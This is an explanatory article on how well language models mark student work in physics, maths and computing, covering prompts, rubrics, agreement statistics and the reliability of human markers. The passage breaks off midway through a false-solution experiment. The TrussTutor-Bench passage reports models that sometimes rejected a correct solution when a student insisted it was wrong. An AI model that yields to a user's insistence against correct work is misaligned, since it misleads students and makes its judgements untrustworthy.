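# How reliably language models grade and comment on student work in science and computing

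## What a language model does when it grades student work

A large language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that takes in text, and in recent versions images, and replies with text. Teachers and researchers use these models to mark student work by giving them a question and a student's answer. The model returns a mark, often with a few sentences of comment. A model used this way is a *model grader*. Researchers judge it mainly by comparing its marks with those human markers gave the same work. *Advances in Auto-Grading with Large Language Models* (Fredrick Eneye, Ijezue and colleagues, 2025) reviews 30 studies of such grading from 2022 to January 2025, on material including multiple-choice questions, essays, computer programs and handwritten answers.

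### One answer, from prompt to mark

Suppose a three-mark physics question asks how fast a stone is moving when it hits the ground after falling 20 metres from rest. Students may take g, the acceleration due to gravity, as 10 m/s² and ignore air resistance. One student writes that mgh = ½mv², so v² = gh = 200 and v = 14 m/s. The correct speed is 20 m/s. The student was right to set the potential energy lost in the fall equal to the kinetic energy gained, but then dropped a factor of two in the algebra.

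To have a model mark this answer, someone has to write a prompt, the text the model receives. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompts used at Durham University. Each prompt begins by telling the model to act as an expert physics examiner, then gives the question, the student's response and the number of marks available. The model must return a whole number between zero and that maximum, in a fixed format that another program can read. For the answer about the stone, the entire output might be a 2.

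Prompts also commonly include a *model solution*, a worked correct answer for the marker to compare with the student's. ("Model" here means exemplary and doesn't refer to a language model.) The marker may then penalise a correct answer that uses a different method. If the solution for the stone starts from the formula v² = 2gh, for example, the student's energy equation matches none of its lines, although the physics is correct. Yeadon and colleagues therefore told the model to credit an alternative method if it was clearly correct. When they substituted a deliberately false solution, the marks moved further from the human ones. The five models in the study (GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which now have successors) had followed the false solution instead of checking the physics.

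Another addition is a *rubric*, the written criteria for giving or deducting marks. A simple one for the stone would give one mark for a valid equation, one for rearranging it correctly and one for the speed with its units. Rubrics in real exams are more detailed. Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models*, studied an exam on typed commands for the Linux operating system. Its rubric listed the accepted solutions to each question, the mistakes students often make and the deduction for each mistake. Such detail is mostly used to decide *partial credit*, the marks for an answer that is only partly right. Under the simple rubric for the stone, the student clearly earns the first mark and loses the second, but teachers would disagree about the third, because 14 m/s follows correctly from the faulty line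 above it.

The general instructions also affect how generously the model marks. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, wrote two versions for a university exam in discrete mathematics, which covers sets, proofs and algorithms. The strict version required explicit evidence and complete justification. In preliminary runs, the model sometimes deducted marks harshly under this version, so they added a lenient one that credited valid ideas even where the notation or wording was poor. They treat the two as different interpretations of partial credit, and neither as the correct one.

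Finally, the prompt may include other students' answers with the marks that humans gave them. Yeadon and colleagues gave the model five marked essays as examples of low, middling and high marks, though the essays' average human marks ranged only from 12.2 to 14.2 out of 20. Grading without any marked examples is called *zero-shot* grading, but the prompt can still contain a rubric or a model solution. Other descriptions of prompts can be unclear too. Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues describe their simpler prompt as having no rubric or reference answer, yet the template they print for it has a slot for the correct answer.

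The prompt determines what the model returns. The Durham prompts for structured questions specify only a number. The Linux prompts specify a grade, in steps of 0.05, and a justification, which for the stone answer might read "correct energy equation, factor of 2 lost in rearranging". The researcher then compares the number with the *reference mark*, which is a human mark or a combination of several. If the teacher gave the stone answer 1 and the model gave it 2, the model's mark was one too high. A single comparison shows very little, so researchers repeat it over hundreds or thousands of answers and summarise the differences statistically.

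Researchers also have to construct the reference marks. In the Linux study, three instructors independently marked all 1,200 responses. At Durham, three markers decided the marks for 1,151 school and textbook questions by majority vote. On 32 of these, all three gave different marks, so the researchers used the rounded average. GPT-3.5 wrote the Durham answers, not students, so the study is a controlled test of marking but does not show how well the same prompts would work on a real class.

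### The mark, the error and the advice

A teacher grading a student's answer to the stone problem can give a mark, identify the error and offer advice. The mark might be 2/3. To identify the error, the teacher might circle the second line, where the factor of two disappeared. The advice might be to put 14 back into the first equation and see that the two sides disagree. People tend to call all three grading, but a marker can do one well and another badly. A model might give a fair mark of 2 but justify it with a mistake the student never made. It might also find the real error but then recommend memorising v² = 2gh, which would not help the student's algebra.

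Studies differ in which of these jobs they test. The Durham results on structured questions cover only marks, because the researchers asked for nothing else. Sapkota and Murshed propose a workflow in which the model returns a score, a rationale tied to the rubric, feedback for the student and a statement of its confidence, and the instructor reviews doubtful cases. Their agreement figures cover only the score.

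A language model can recognise that a student's solution is wrong without finding the error. In *TrussTutor-Bench*, Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models worked solutions to problems about trusses, the frameworks of straight bars found in bridges and roofs. Each model had to say whether the work was correct, identify the first wrong step and write an explanation for the student. In the two tests with a planted error, the models failed on only 84 of 2,795 responses. In 50 of those 84, the model correctly judged the work to be wrong but pointed to the wrong step. The researchers did not score the explanations, and they note that a model can identify the right step and still give the wrong reason. Whether written comments are correct and whether students can use them must therefore be tested separately.

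### Grading before language models

Automatic grading is much older than language models, and it began with programs because a computer can run them. In *Automatic graders for programming classes* (1960), Jack Hollingsworth described a grader at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute that ran on an IBM 650, a punched-card computer, and took five minutes to process its first batch of twenty student programs. According to *Spelunking CACM, vol. 3 (1960)* (2021), a blog post about the paper, the grader loaded a student's program, set up input data, ran the program, compared the output with the expected value and punched a card to report any mismatch. Programming courses still rely on such checks, now called unit tests. They show whether a program gives the right outputs, but they are little help in grading a program that is nearly right and no help in grading an essay.

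Work on grading essays by computer followed soon after, when Ellis Page began Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. His 1967 paper, *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, reports a first trial on 272 school essays, each marked by at least four teachers. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and the computer took 30 surface measurements, including comma count, average word length and essay length. Page called these "proxes" because they stood in for qualities the machine could not measure, such as apt word choice. A statistical procedure then weighted the proxes to predict the teachers' marks as closely as possible. The predictions correlated with those marks at 0.71, where 1 would be perfect. On another 138 essays, the computer agreed with individual teachers about as well as the teachers agreed with one another.

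This was a striking result for a program that, by Page's own account, largely ignored word order. It also shows that a grader can match human marks without understanding what the writer is arguing. Page was more cautious about comments, and thought that writing suitable ones for the student would in some cases "tax any system which may be foreseen".

Science answers posed a different problem because the marker cares much more about what the student knows than about style. Madnani, Loukina and Cahill (2017), in *A Large Scale Quantitative Exploration of Modeling Strategies for Content Scoring*, describe the usual approach at Educational Testing Service, a large American testing organisation. For each question, they took a set of human-marked answers and recorded which words, word pairs, fragments of spelling and grammatical links each answer contained, using about 46,000 yes-or-no features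 per question. A program then learned which features went with high marks. The fragments of spelling helped a student who wrote "temprature increase" get credit for the idea. But each question generally needed its own scorer, and the 89 science questions in the study had between 454 and 5,824 human-marked answers each, far more than a lecturer with one class could collect. Some other systems measured how closely an answer resembled a reference answer. These could serve several questions at once, but scorers trained on marked answers often did better when there were plenty of them. Hand-written rules did not solve this problem either, because they rarely cover all the valid answers that students produce (*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, 2026).

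Language models removed this step. The developer has already trained the model on a wide range of text, so the teacher only has to put the new question in the prompt. The same model can grade the stone problem, a proof and a Linux command one after another, however the students word their answers, and it can write the comments that Page thought so difficult.

A department that wants to rely on a model grader still has to collect human marks to show that the model's marks are right, though it no longer needs them for training. For each model, *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) used 153 human-marked assignments to choose a prompt, then measured agreement on 608 others. Agreement was only moderate overall and varied widely between institutions, so a department cannot safely rely on an agreement figure from another university or another prompt.

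### The work to be graded

Short answers, from a phrase to a paragraph, are the simplest case, although two correct answers may have almost no words in common. Command lines are even shorter, but small errors matter much more. In Linux, "ls -la" and "ls -al" do the same thing, but leaving out one letter can change which files the command lists. Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues chose command lines partly because exact text matching rejects equivalent commands and gives no credit for nearly correct ones. Longer pieces of code pose the same difficulty on a larger scale, but it helps that a computer can run them.

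In multi-step problems, like the one about the stone, the model has to deal with partial credit and errors that carry through from one line to the next. In a proof, the argument is the answer, so there may be no final number to check. If the student worked by hand, the model must also read the handwriting. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) found that the model agreed more closely with human marks when it graded page by page, but this took more time.

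Essays and reports leave the most to the marker's judgement, since many different answers could be good. Grading plots requires a model that accepts images. Yeadon and colleagues wrote a scale from 0 to 5 for plots, where 5 meant a scientifically correct and clear graph with sensible axes and units, and 2 meant a graph whose message was wrong or unclear.

### Why solving is not grading

Language models have become very good at exam questions, but marking takes more than being able to solve the problem. A model that solves the stone problem can tell that 14 m/s is wrong, but it cannot work out how many marks the student should get from that number alone. A correct final answer is sometimes misleading too. A student who wrote "it falls 20 m, so v = 20 m/s" would have the right speed but no physics to support it. To grade either answer, the model has to follow the student's reasoning, find any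 point where it fails, and recognise sound methods that it would not have chosen itself.

A model's ability to solve problems is partly related to its ability to grade them. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) compared model and human marks on handwritten solutions. Models that solved more problems made smaller errors on imperfect scripts, but in one comparison differences in solving ability accounted for only about 46% of the variation in grading error. On perfect scripts, every model came very close to the human marks. Errors were larger on imperfect scripts, so a trial made up mostly of strong students' work would make almost any model look more accurate than it is.

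In *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026) had the same model solve math problems and check other solutions to them. GPT-5 solved 97.4% of a set of school word problems, but when asked to find the first wrong step in other solutions, it chose the same step as human annotators in only 4.8% of the flawed ones. Part of this gap comes from how the steps are numbered. The benchmark counts from zero, and in one case the older GPT-4 quoted the claim that the annotator had flagged but gave its step number as 3 instead of 2. The 4.8% score therefore doesn't separate errors the model missed from errors it may have found but misnumbered. Individual examples are more informative than this score. In one, GPT-4 failed to solve an algebra problem but correctly judged every step of another solution to be sound.

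The later models in *TrussTutor-Bench* (October 2026) did far better at finding errors. All thirteen caught and located at least 90% of the planted errors, but the conditions were easy. The solutions were typeset, each contained at most one mistake, and the mistake was nearly always in the first or second step. The models had more trouble with correct work. When a student's message insisted that a correct solution was wrong, GPT-5.6 Sol confirmed the solution only 78.0% of the time, although it had solved 95.5% of the problems itself. Claude Fable 5.1 solved fewer, 86.0%, but confirmed 92.5%. Apostolakis and colleagues did not also ask about the same correct work neutrally, so they cannot say how much of the difference comes from giving in to the student and how much from a general readiness to find fault. Either tendency would matter in a marker, and the models' problem-solving scores were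 poor predictors of both.

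## Measuring agreement with human markers

The statistic researchers use to summarise the marks can change which grader looks best. In an invented example, a teacher gives five answers marks of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of 5. Three model graders then mark the same answers in the same order.

| | Machine A | Machine B | Machine C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |
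| Exact agreement | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Mean absolute error (MAE) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Signed bias | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.89 | −1.00 |
| Spearman correlation | 1.00 | 0.89 | −1.00 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) | 0.80 | 0.67 | −1.00 |
| Intraclass correlation (ICC), consistency | 1.00 | 0.67 | −1.00 |
| Bland–Altman limits | −1 to −1 | −2 to +2 | −6.3 to +6.3 |

Machine A ranks the answers in the same order as the teacher but scores each answer one mark lower. Machine B is right on average but gives the three middle answers the same mark. Machine C reverses the teacher's order.

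### The size and direction of the gaps

*Exact agreement* is the share of answers on which the two marks are identical. It doesn't measure how far apart the other marks are, so B and C tie at 20%, because each matches the teacher only on the middle answer. Exact agreement can also be high just because most of the work gets the same mark. *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* (Meadows and Billington, 2005) cites a demonstration that two judges can agree on 96% of cases while their ratings correlate at only 0.39. Some studies also count a mark as agreeing if it is within one of the human mark. This is a weak test on a three-mark question, since a grader that gave every answer 2 would count as agreeing on all answers except those worth 0.

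*Mean absolute error*, or MAE, is the average size of the gap between the two marks, ignoring its direction. Dividing it by the marks available gives the fractional MAE, which can be roughly compared between questions worth different amounts. It is 0.20 for Machine A and 0.16 for Machine B. A grader can have a low MAE without being able to tell strong work from weak. One that gave 3 to all five answers would have an MAE of 1.2, not much worse than Machine A's, and in a class where every answer deserved about 3, its MAE would be close to zero.

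*Signed bias* is the average of the machine mark minus the human mark, so a negative figure means the machine is harsher. It measures A's fault exactly. But gaps in opposite directions cancel, so C has a bias of zero even though it gives the worst answer full marks.

### Order

*Pearson's correlation* measures how closely the points lie to a straight line when machine marks are plotted against human marks. It is the covariance of the two sets of marks divided by the product of their standard deviations, and runs from −1 to 1. *Spearman's correlation* applies the same calculation to ranks instead of marks, with tied answers sharing an average rank, so it depends only on the order. B scores slightly below 1 on this measure because of its ties, although it never places a worse answer above a better one.

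Neither correlation changes when a grader takes the same amount off every mark, which is why A scores a perfect 1. Even without such a shift, marks with a high correlation can contain large errors. *Quantifying marker agreement* (Bramley, 2007) gives an invented set of marks for a 20-mark essay, in which one marker's marks correlate at 0.90 with the senior examiner's but differ by three marks or more on several essays.

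### Quadratic weighted kappa

*Quadratic weighted kappa*, or QWK, combines order and distance in one figure. It was the most common measure in the 65 studies of essay scoring that Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, reviewed. The standard formula is

QWK = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (ℓ − 1)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of answers that got mark i from the human and mark j from the machine, and ℓ is the number of possible marks. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if the machine's marks were shuffled at random among the answers. The weight wᵢⱼ makes a gap of two marks count four times as much as a gap of one.

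Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, show that the tables of counts are unnecessary. The top of the fraction is just the sum of the squared gaps. The bottom is the sum to expect if every human mark were equally likely to meet every machine mark, and the average squared gap over all those pairings is the two variances plus the squared difference of the means. The factor (ℓ − 1)² appears in both and cancels, which leaves

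QWK = 1 − (mean squared gap) / (variance of human marks + variance of machine marks + squared difference of means)

The teacher's marks have a variance of 2, calculated by dividing by the number of answers. Machine A has the same variance, a mean one mark lower and a mean squared gap of 1, so its QWK is 1 − 1/(2 + 2 + 1) = 0.80. Machine B has the teacher's mean, a variance of 0.4 and a mean squared gap of 0.8, so its QWK is 1 − 0.8/(2 + 0.4 + 0) = 0.67. Machine C has the teacher's mean and variance but a mean squared gap of 8, so its QWK is 1 − 8/(2 + 2 + 0) = −1. A grader that shuffled the teacher's marks at random would have an average QWK of 0.

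The formula can also be written as twice the covariance divided by the same denominator. QWK is therefore Pearson's correlation multiplied by a factor that reaches 1 only when the two sets of marks have the same mean and the same spread. A's QWK is a fifth lower than its perfect correlation because its mean is too low, and B's is a quarter lower than its correlation of 0.89 because its spread is too small. Some studies remove this factor by dividing QWK by the highest value that the two collections of marks allow. A and B would then both score 1. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* reports a normalised QWK of 0.67 and an ordinary QWK of 0.49 for Claude Opus 4.6 on psychology assignments from Cambridge, marked in March 2026.

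Because QWK depends partly on the spread of marks, a grader can raise its QWK by exaggerating how far its marks fall from the mean. Vaughn and Justice proved that, for a linear model, the predictions that maximize QWK are the least-squares predictions stretched away from the mean by a factor of 1/QWK. In the psychology study, Claude's marks were too low on average, and adding 3.9 points to each raised QWK from 0.39 to 0.46 and cut MAE from 7.4 to 6.7 points out of 100. Also stretching the marks to match the human spread raised QWK to 0.49, but MAE rose to 7.6, higher than with no correction, because the stretching enlarged the errors along with the real differences between assignments.

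Bramley thinks kappa is a poor choice for exam boards, because a board already expects its markers to do better than chance and wants to know how far they fall short of perfection. He also objects that kappa depends on how the marks are distributed. Machine B shows how much this can matter. If we remove the weakest and strongest answers from the example, the machine still gives the remaining three answers 3, 3 and 3, while the teacher gives them 2, 3 and 4. MAE improves slightly, from 0.80 to 0.67, but QWK falls from 0.67 to 0.

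Verbal labels for QWK are therefore unreliable. Li and colleagues use a common scale on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "good", but the same grader could get either label depending on how varied the students are. They prefer QWK to a correlation because it detects a grader that is consistently too harsh, and that reason still holds. QWK is most useful for comparing graders on the same set of work.

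### Intraclass correlation and Bland–Altman limits

The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, is the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the pieces of work rather than from the markers or error. One version, consistency, ignores a constant difference in harshness, so Machine A gets 1.00. Another, absolute agreement, counts that difference as disagreement and gives A 0.83. This is close to A's QWK of 0.80, and with more answers the two would be almost equal. *Analysis of the weighted kappa and its maximum with Markov moves* (2020) notes this link between QWK and the ICC but warns that weighted kappa can behave oddly on some data. Some researchers use Lin's concordance correlation coefficient for marks on a continuous scale. *Fiducial Confidence Intervals for Agreement Measures Among Raters* (2025) gives it the same form, one minus the expected squared gap divided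 by its value for unrelated marks.

An ICC may also describe one marker's marks or the average of a panel's, and the average is normally more reliable. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports both for its human raters, then compares the average human score with the average score from several models. A high figure from that comparison would not mean that any one model agrees that well with any one person. Like QWK, every version of the ICC falls when the students are all of similar ability. Meadows and Billington illustrate this with an IQ test, whose scores would be less reliable among rocket scientists than among adults chosen at random.

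*Bland–Altman limits*, which are in units of marks, are the average difference plus and minus about two standard deviations of the differences. If the differences follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them fall between the limits. Both limits are −1 for A, because its error never varies, while B's limits are −2 and +2.

B gives the two weakest answers a mark too many and the two strongest a mark too few. These limits alone would not show that pattern, because the same four errors scattered at random would produce the same limits. The pattern appears when researchers plot each difference against the quality of the work. Bland and Altman put the average of the two marks on the horizontal axis. Bramley uses the senior examiner's mark for simplicity, but then random error in that mark can create a pattern by itself. If the examiner happens to undermark an answer, it appears weaker than it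 is and the other marker appears too generous.

B has the smaller average error but A ranks the answers better, so no single number can show which is the better grader. If the marks go straight onto a transcript, B is slightly better. A is better for picking out the best work, and its errors are easier to correct. If a trial showed that A was harsh, a department could add one mark to everything, but it couldn't tell from B's three identical marks which of those answers was the best. Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues report a correlation, the ICC, weighted kappa, MAE and a Bland–Altman analysis together. They need the Bland–Altman analysis partly because they use the consistency form of the ICC, which would miss a model that was uniformly harsh.

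### How closely human markers agree

Human markers disagree too, often by a lot. Meadows and Billington describe a 1912 study in which Starch and Elliott had 142 English teachers mark copies of the same school paper. The marks ranged from 50 to 98 out of 100. Mathematics teachers' marks for a geometry paper varied even more, though Starch and Elliott had expected them to vary less.

Later work mostly reports correlations between pairs of markers. Laming (1990) examined two years of a university examination in which neither marker saw the other's marks. The correlations ranged from 0.47 to 0.72 in one year and from 0.13 to 0.37 in the other, which Laming thought too low to support the degree classes the students received. Dracup (1997) found correlations of 0.47 to 0.93 on the compulsory units of a psychology degree. On some optional units, which had fewer students, the two markers' marks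 had no statistically significant correlation. But when Dracup averaged each student's marks across all units, the first and second markers' averages correlated at 0.93, so the degree result could be dependable even though many of the individual marks were not.

The psychology study of language models takes its human benchmark from these papers. It quotes Dracup's range of 0.47 to 0.93 and Laming's figure for the better year, but not for the worse one. GPT-5.4's rank-order agreement with the Cambridge marks, 0.67, falls inside Dracup's range, but the range is wide enough to include very different results, and it comes from other students' work, marked decades earlier. It shows that human marks vary, but not how well two people would have agreed on these assignments.

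Agreement is usually higher in mathematics and physical science. Meadows and Billington report correlations of 0.9 or above for university physics and electronic engineering scripts in the 1970s, and of 0.99 or more for the 1977 O-level mathematics papers, taken at about 16. Correlations for the 1976 A-level English papers were 0.73 to 0.85. Question format explains part of the difference. Examiners agreed most on highly structured questions with detailed mark schemes, and essays caused the most trouble in every subject at the Open University.

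Human markers do not always agree as closely in computing as in mathematics. Messer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?*, asked 28 people to grade 40 beginners' Java programs each. They were split into groups of four, and the members of each group marked the same programs with a shared rubric. Messer measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and can handle any number of markers. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. The groups averaged 0.2 for correctness and below 0.1 for elegance, readability and documentation. A model could therefore mark very well and still appear to fail if it were tested against just one of these graders.

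Two sets of marks can correlate highly and still give some students different grades. When moderators re-marked English and mathematics coursework in a 1992 study, their marks correlated at 0.87 to 0.97, yet about 20% of the candidates would have received a different grade.

### The human ceiling

A model cannot match human marks more closely than the errors in those marks allow. This limit is the *human ceiling*, and classical test theory provides a way to estimate it. The theory treats a mark X as a true score T plus a random error E:

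X = T + E

In marking, the true score T of a piece of work is the average mark it would get from a very large number of comparable markers. The *reliability* of the marks, r, is the share of their variance that comes from T. If one marker's marks have a variance of 1, the true scores have a variance of r and the errors a variance of 1 − r. If two such markers make independent errors, their marks are correlated only through T, and the correlation is r. Researchers can therefore estimate reliability by having two people mark the same work.

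Now suppose k markers each mark the work and someone averages the results. T stays the same, but the independent errors partly cancel and their variance falls to (1 − r)/k. The reliability of the average is therefore

r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

A perfect marker would give T every time. Its covariance with the average mark is the variance of T, which is r. Dividing by the two standard deviations, √r for the perfect marker and √(r + (1 − r)/k) for the average, gives

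highest possible correlation = √[kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)]

The table shows the correlation that a perfect marker would reach with the reference marks. This correlation is the square root of the reference marks' reliability. Meadows and Billington give both parts of the result in the setting where psychologists first used them, with extra test questions instead of extra markers.

| Reliability of one marker | One human marker | Average of two | Average of three |
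|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The highest possible correlation between a model and a human marker is above the correlation between two humans. If the reliability of a single marker is 0.5, two human markers correlate at 0.5, but a perfect marker would correlate with either of them at 0.71. A model that reached 0.6 against one human would agree with that person more closely than a second human does, and could still improve. Averaging the marks of more people raises this limit slowly. With a single-marker reliability of 0.5, the average of nine markers has a reliability of 0.9.

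Other measures have ceilings too. With the same reliability of 0.5 and a single human marker, the perfect marker's QWK would be 0.67. The perfect marker would also use a narrower range of marks than the human, a pattern called *compression*, because the human's marks vary with their errors as well as with real differences between students. Some of the compression that researchers find in machine marks would therefore appear even with a perfect machine.

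In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 raters scored the same 140 performances on a second-language speaking test, which allows an unusually thorough check of the formula. With so many raters, their average contained very little random error. The reliability of one rater's fluency scores was only 0.37. The formula then predicts that a typical rater should correlate with the average at about 0.60, and the observed correlations across the ten criteria were 0.57 to 0.62. A perfect grader could therefore correlate at about 0.99 with the average of all 80 raters, but only at about 0.61 with a single rater.

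The theory assumes that raters are equally reliable, but in the same data the median rater's correlation with the average was 0.73, well above the mean correlation of 0.62, so some raters must have been much worse than the rest. The theory also assumes that raters' errors are independent, but a second marker who can see the first mark will tend to stay close to it, which makes the marks look more reliable than they are.

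Some researchers divide a model's correlation by the ceiling to estimate how well it would agree with error-free marks. A correlation of 0.6 under a ceiling of 0.71 becomes 0.85. Meadows and Billington caution that such corrected figures look better than anything achievable in practice, and any error in the reliability estimate also affects the corrected figure. The correction can help explain a low correlation, but it doesn't change the marks students receive.

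### Reliability and validity

Markers can agree with one another and still reward the wrong thing. Suppose two teachers marking the falling-stone problem give full marks for the formula v² = 2gh and nothing for an argument from energy. They will agree perfectly, and both will be wrong about every student who used energy correctly. Their marks are reliable but lack *validity*, because they don't measure what they are supposed to measure. In the theory above, this shared mistake is part of the true score T, which is only the average mark that markers of that kind would give.

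Efforts to improve reliability can damage validity. Meadows and Billington note that a stricter mark scheme often makes markers more consistent, but also prevents them from rewarding a good answer that the scheme's writer did not foresee. Some reliability is still necessary, because a mark that depends mostly on who read the script cannot be a valid measure of the student's work.

The psychology assignments show the difference between reliability and validity in language models. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed closely with one another, with an ICC of 0.91 for their average mark. They agreed most at Manchester Metropolitan University, where they matched the human marks worst, so their agreement was no sign that they were right. Among the surface features of the writing, sentence complexity and readability predicted the models' average mark but had no detectable relationship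 with the human marks. Surface features and the university together explained 32% to 37% of the variation in each model's marks and 11% of the variation in the human marks.

Random error in the human marks accounts for some of that last difference, because no feature of the writing can predict such error. It less easily explains the result for sentence complexity, to which human markers gave no detectable weight. That result is still a correlation, and complex sentences may go along with some other quality that affected the models' marks. A direct test would change an answer's style but not its content and check whether the mark changed.

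### When the human marks are in doubt

Human marks this unreliable may still be useful for judging a machine. SEDA's *Most assessment involves unreliable professional judgement* (2024), from a British association for people who support university teaching, argues that professional judgement can be unreliable and still worth having. It also recounts studies of marking on a psychology degree in which adding second markers made matters worse. The formula for averaging predicts the opposite, but it assumes that the markers are equally good. The average of two independent marks is less accurate than the first mark alone if the second marker's error variance is more than three times the first's. Two markers who negotiate a mark instead of averaging may also do worse than the formula predicts if the more confident marker is less accurate.

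The objection does rule out some conclusions. A disagreement between a model and one human about an essay does not, on its own, show which of them made the mistake. It is also unfair to compare a model's correlation with the average of three markers to the correlation between two individual humans, because a higher correlation is possible with the average. It would be fairer to leave each human out in turn and compare both that person and the model with the average of the others.

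The objection is much weaker when the model and the human markers are compared on the same work, because difficult essays and vague criteria that lower human agreement also affect the model. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) made this comparison for 14 studies in which people had sorted texts into categories. In the seven with better human agreement, the humans averaged an alpha of 0.61, and all but the oldest model agreed with them at 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven, the humans averaged 0.28 and those models reached 0.29 to 0.44. An alpha of 0.4 would be worse than human agreement in the first group and better in the second. The same reasoning applies to marking student work, although the task is different. Such a comparison can show only that a model agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, and the model and the people may all be making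 the same mistake.

Comparisons between two models are also fairly reliable if both mark the same work and researchers use the same reference marks. Random human error lowers both correlations in the same proportion, so with enough scripts the better model should still have the higher correlation. A bias shared by the human markers is a bigger problem, because it favours whichever model has the same bias. Random error also has little effect on measures of signed bias, because it averages out over many scripts. Signed bias can show that a model is harsher than a particular group of markers, but not that the markers' standard was right.

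The strongest comparisons use work whose correct mark is not in dispute. Bramley describes how exam boards check human markers this way, by including scripts with known marks among those to be graded. Bramley uses "accuracy" only for such cases, and "agreement" when the other mark is a colleague's judgement of an essay. Researchers can test a model in the same way by giving it a physics solution with a planted error, or a command that either works or does not. This is much harder with essays, which seldom have one correct mark. Where human markers barely agree, as on the Durham physics essays, a low correlation with their marks is almost no evidence of how well the model grades. On the Linux examination, the three instructors agreed almost perfectly, so any sizeable gap between their marks and a model's needs an explanation other than human error.

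## How the format of the task changes agreement: physics problems, essays and plots

A model that marks calculations well may mark essays badly. This is hard to show by comparing separate studies, because they use different models, prompts and human markers. Yeadon and colleagues avoided part of this problem by having the same models mark four kinds of physics work: university exam questions, school and textbook questions, short essays and scientific plots. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1, all current at the end of 2025. They also averaged the models' marks into a "committee" mark.

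| Work | What the models had besides the question | Fractional MAE of the committee | Spearman correlation of single models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 771 exam questions | Nothing | 0.216 | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| 1,151 school and textbook questions | Nothing | 0.127 | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| | Correct solution | 0.083 | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| | False solution | 0.316 | 0.59 to 0.74 |
| 55 scripts of five essays | Nothing | 0.134 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
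| | Marking guidance | 0.129 | −0.10 to 0.05 |
| | Guidance and marked examples | 0.032 | −0.02 to 0.11 |
| 1,400 plots | A scale from 0 to 5 | 0.06 to 0.10 (single models) | 0.84 to 0.91 |

When the models marked essays with the help of examples, their error was the smallest in the table, but their ranking of the essays did not match the humans' ranking at all.

### Exam questions and textbook problems

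The exam questions came from Durham papers set between 2018 and 2022, on subjects from first-year foundations to theoretical astrophysics. Durham does not release the solutions, so the models had to work out what a good answer would contain. The 22 people who set the questions supplied the reference marks. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest fractional error, 0.202, and DeepSeek-V3.2 the highest, 0.250. Either is an error of about one mark on a five-mark question. The models put the answers in roughly the right order, and averaging their marks raised the best correlation only from 0.69 to 0.70.

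Only one person marked each answer, so it is unknown how much better a grader could have done on these questions. If a second setter's marks correlated with the first's at 0.7, for instance, the marks of even a perfect grader would correlate with the first setter's at only 0.84.

The other structured questions came from GCSE papers (taken by English students at about 16), A-level papers (taken at about 18) and university textbooks. These questions have published solutions, so Yeadon and colleagues could test the models with and without them. Giving the models the correct solution reduced the committee's error by about a third, from 0.127 to 0.083. The three human markers had an average error of 0.051 against their own majority vote. That comparison favours the humans a little, because each of them helped to decide the reference mark.

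Even without solutions, the models made smaller errors on these questions than on the university exams. Most of the school and textbook questions were worth one or two marks, while most exam questions were worth three to six. In both sets, the number of marks available explained only about a fifth of the variation in the size of the errors (R² of 0.19 to 0.21), so it is a poor guide to whether a model will mark a question correctly. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that longer derivations are harder to mark because the marker must judge several connected steps. Part of the association may also arise because questions worth more marks allow larger errors. They describe the error as absolute, so a grader can be five marks out on a five-mark question but only one mark out on a one-mark question.

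These errors are probably larger than necessary because the prompts asked only for a mark. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to reason step by step before giving its mark, its error on the school and textbook questions fell from 0.185 to 0.108 without solutions and from 0.112 to 0.066 with them. Working through the problem presumably helped the model detect wrong numbers that it would otherwise have missed.

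### Marking against a false solution

A model that grades more accurately when it has the solution might be using it to check the physics, or it might only be comparing the student's answer with the solution's. To find out, Yeadon and colleagues replaced each correct solution with a corrupted one. DeepSeek-V3.2 made these mechanically, by multiplying or dividing the answer by ten, flipping its sign, doubling the main number, replacing zero with a non-zero value, or swapping the correct option in a multiple-choice question for a wrong one. For the falling stone, the false solution might give 40 m/s, but a marker who checked the physics would still give full marks to a student who found 20 m/s.

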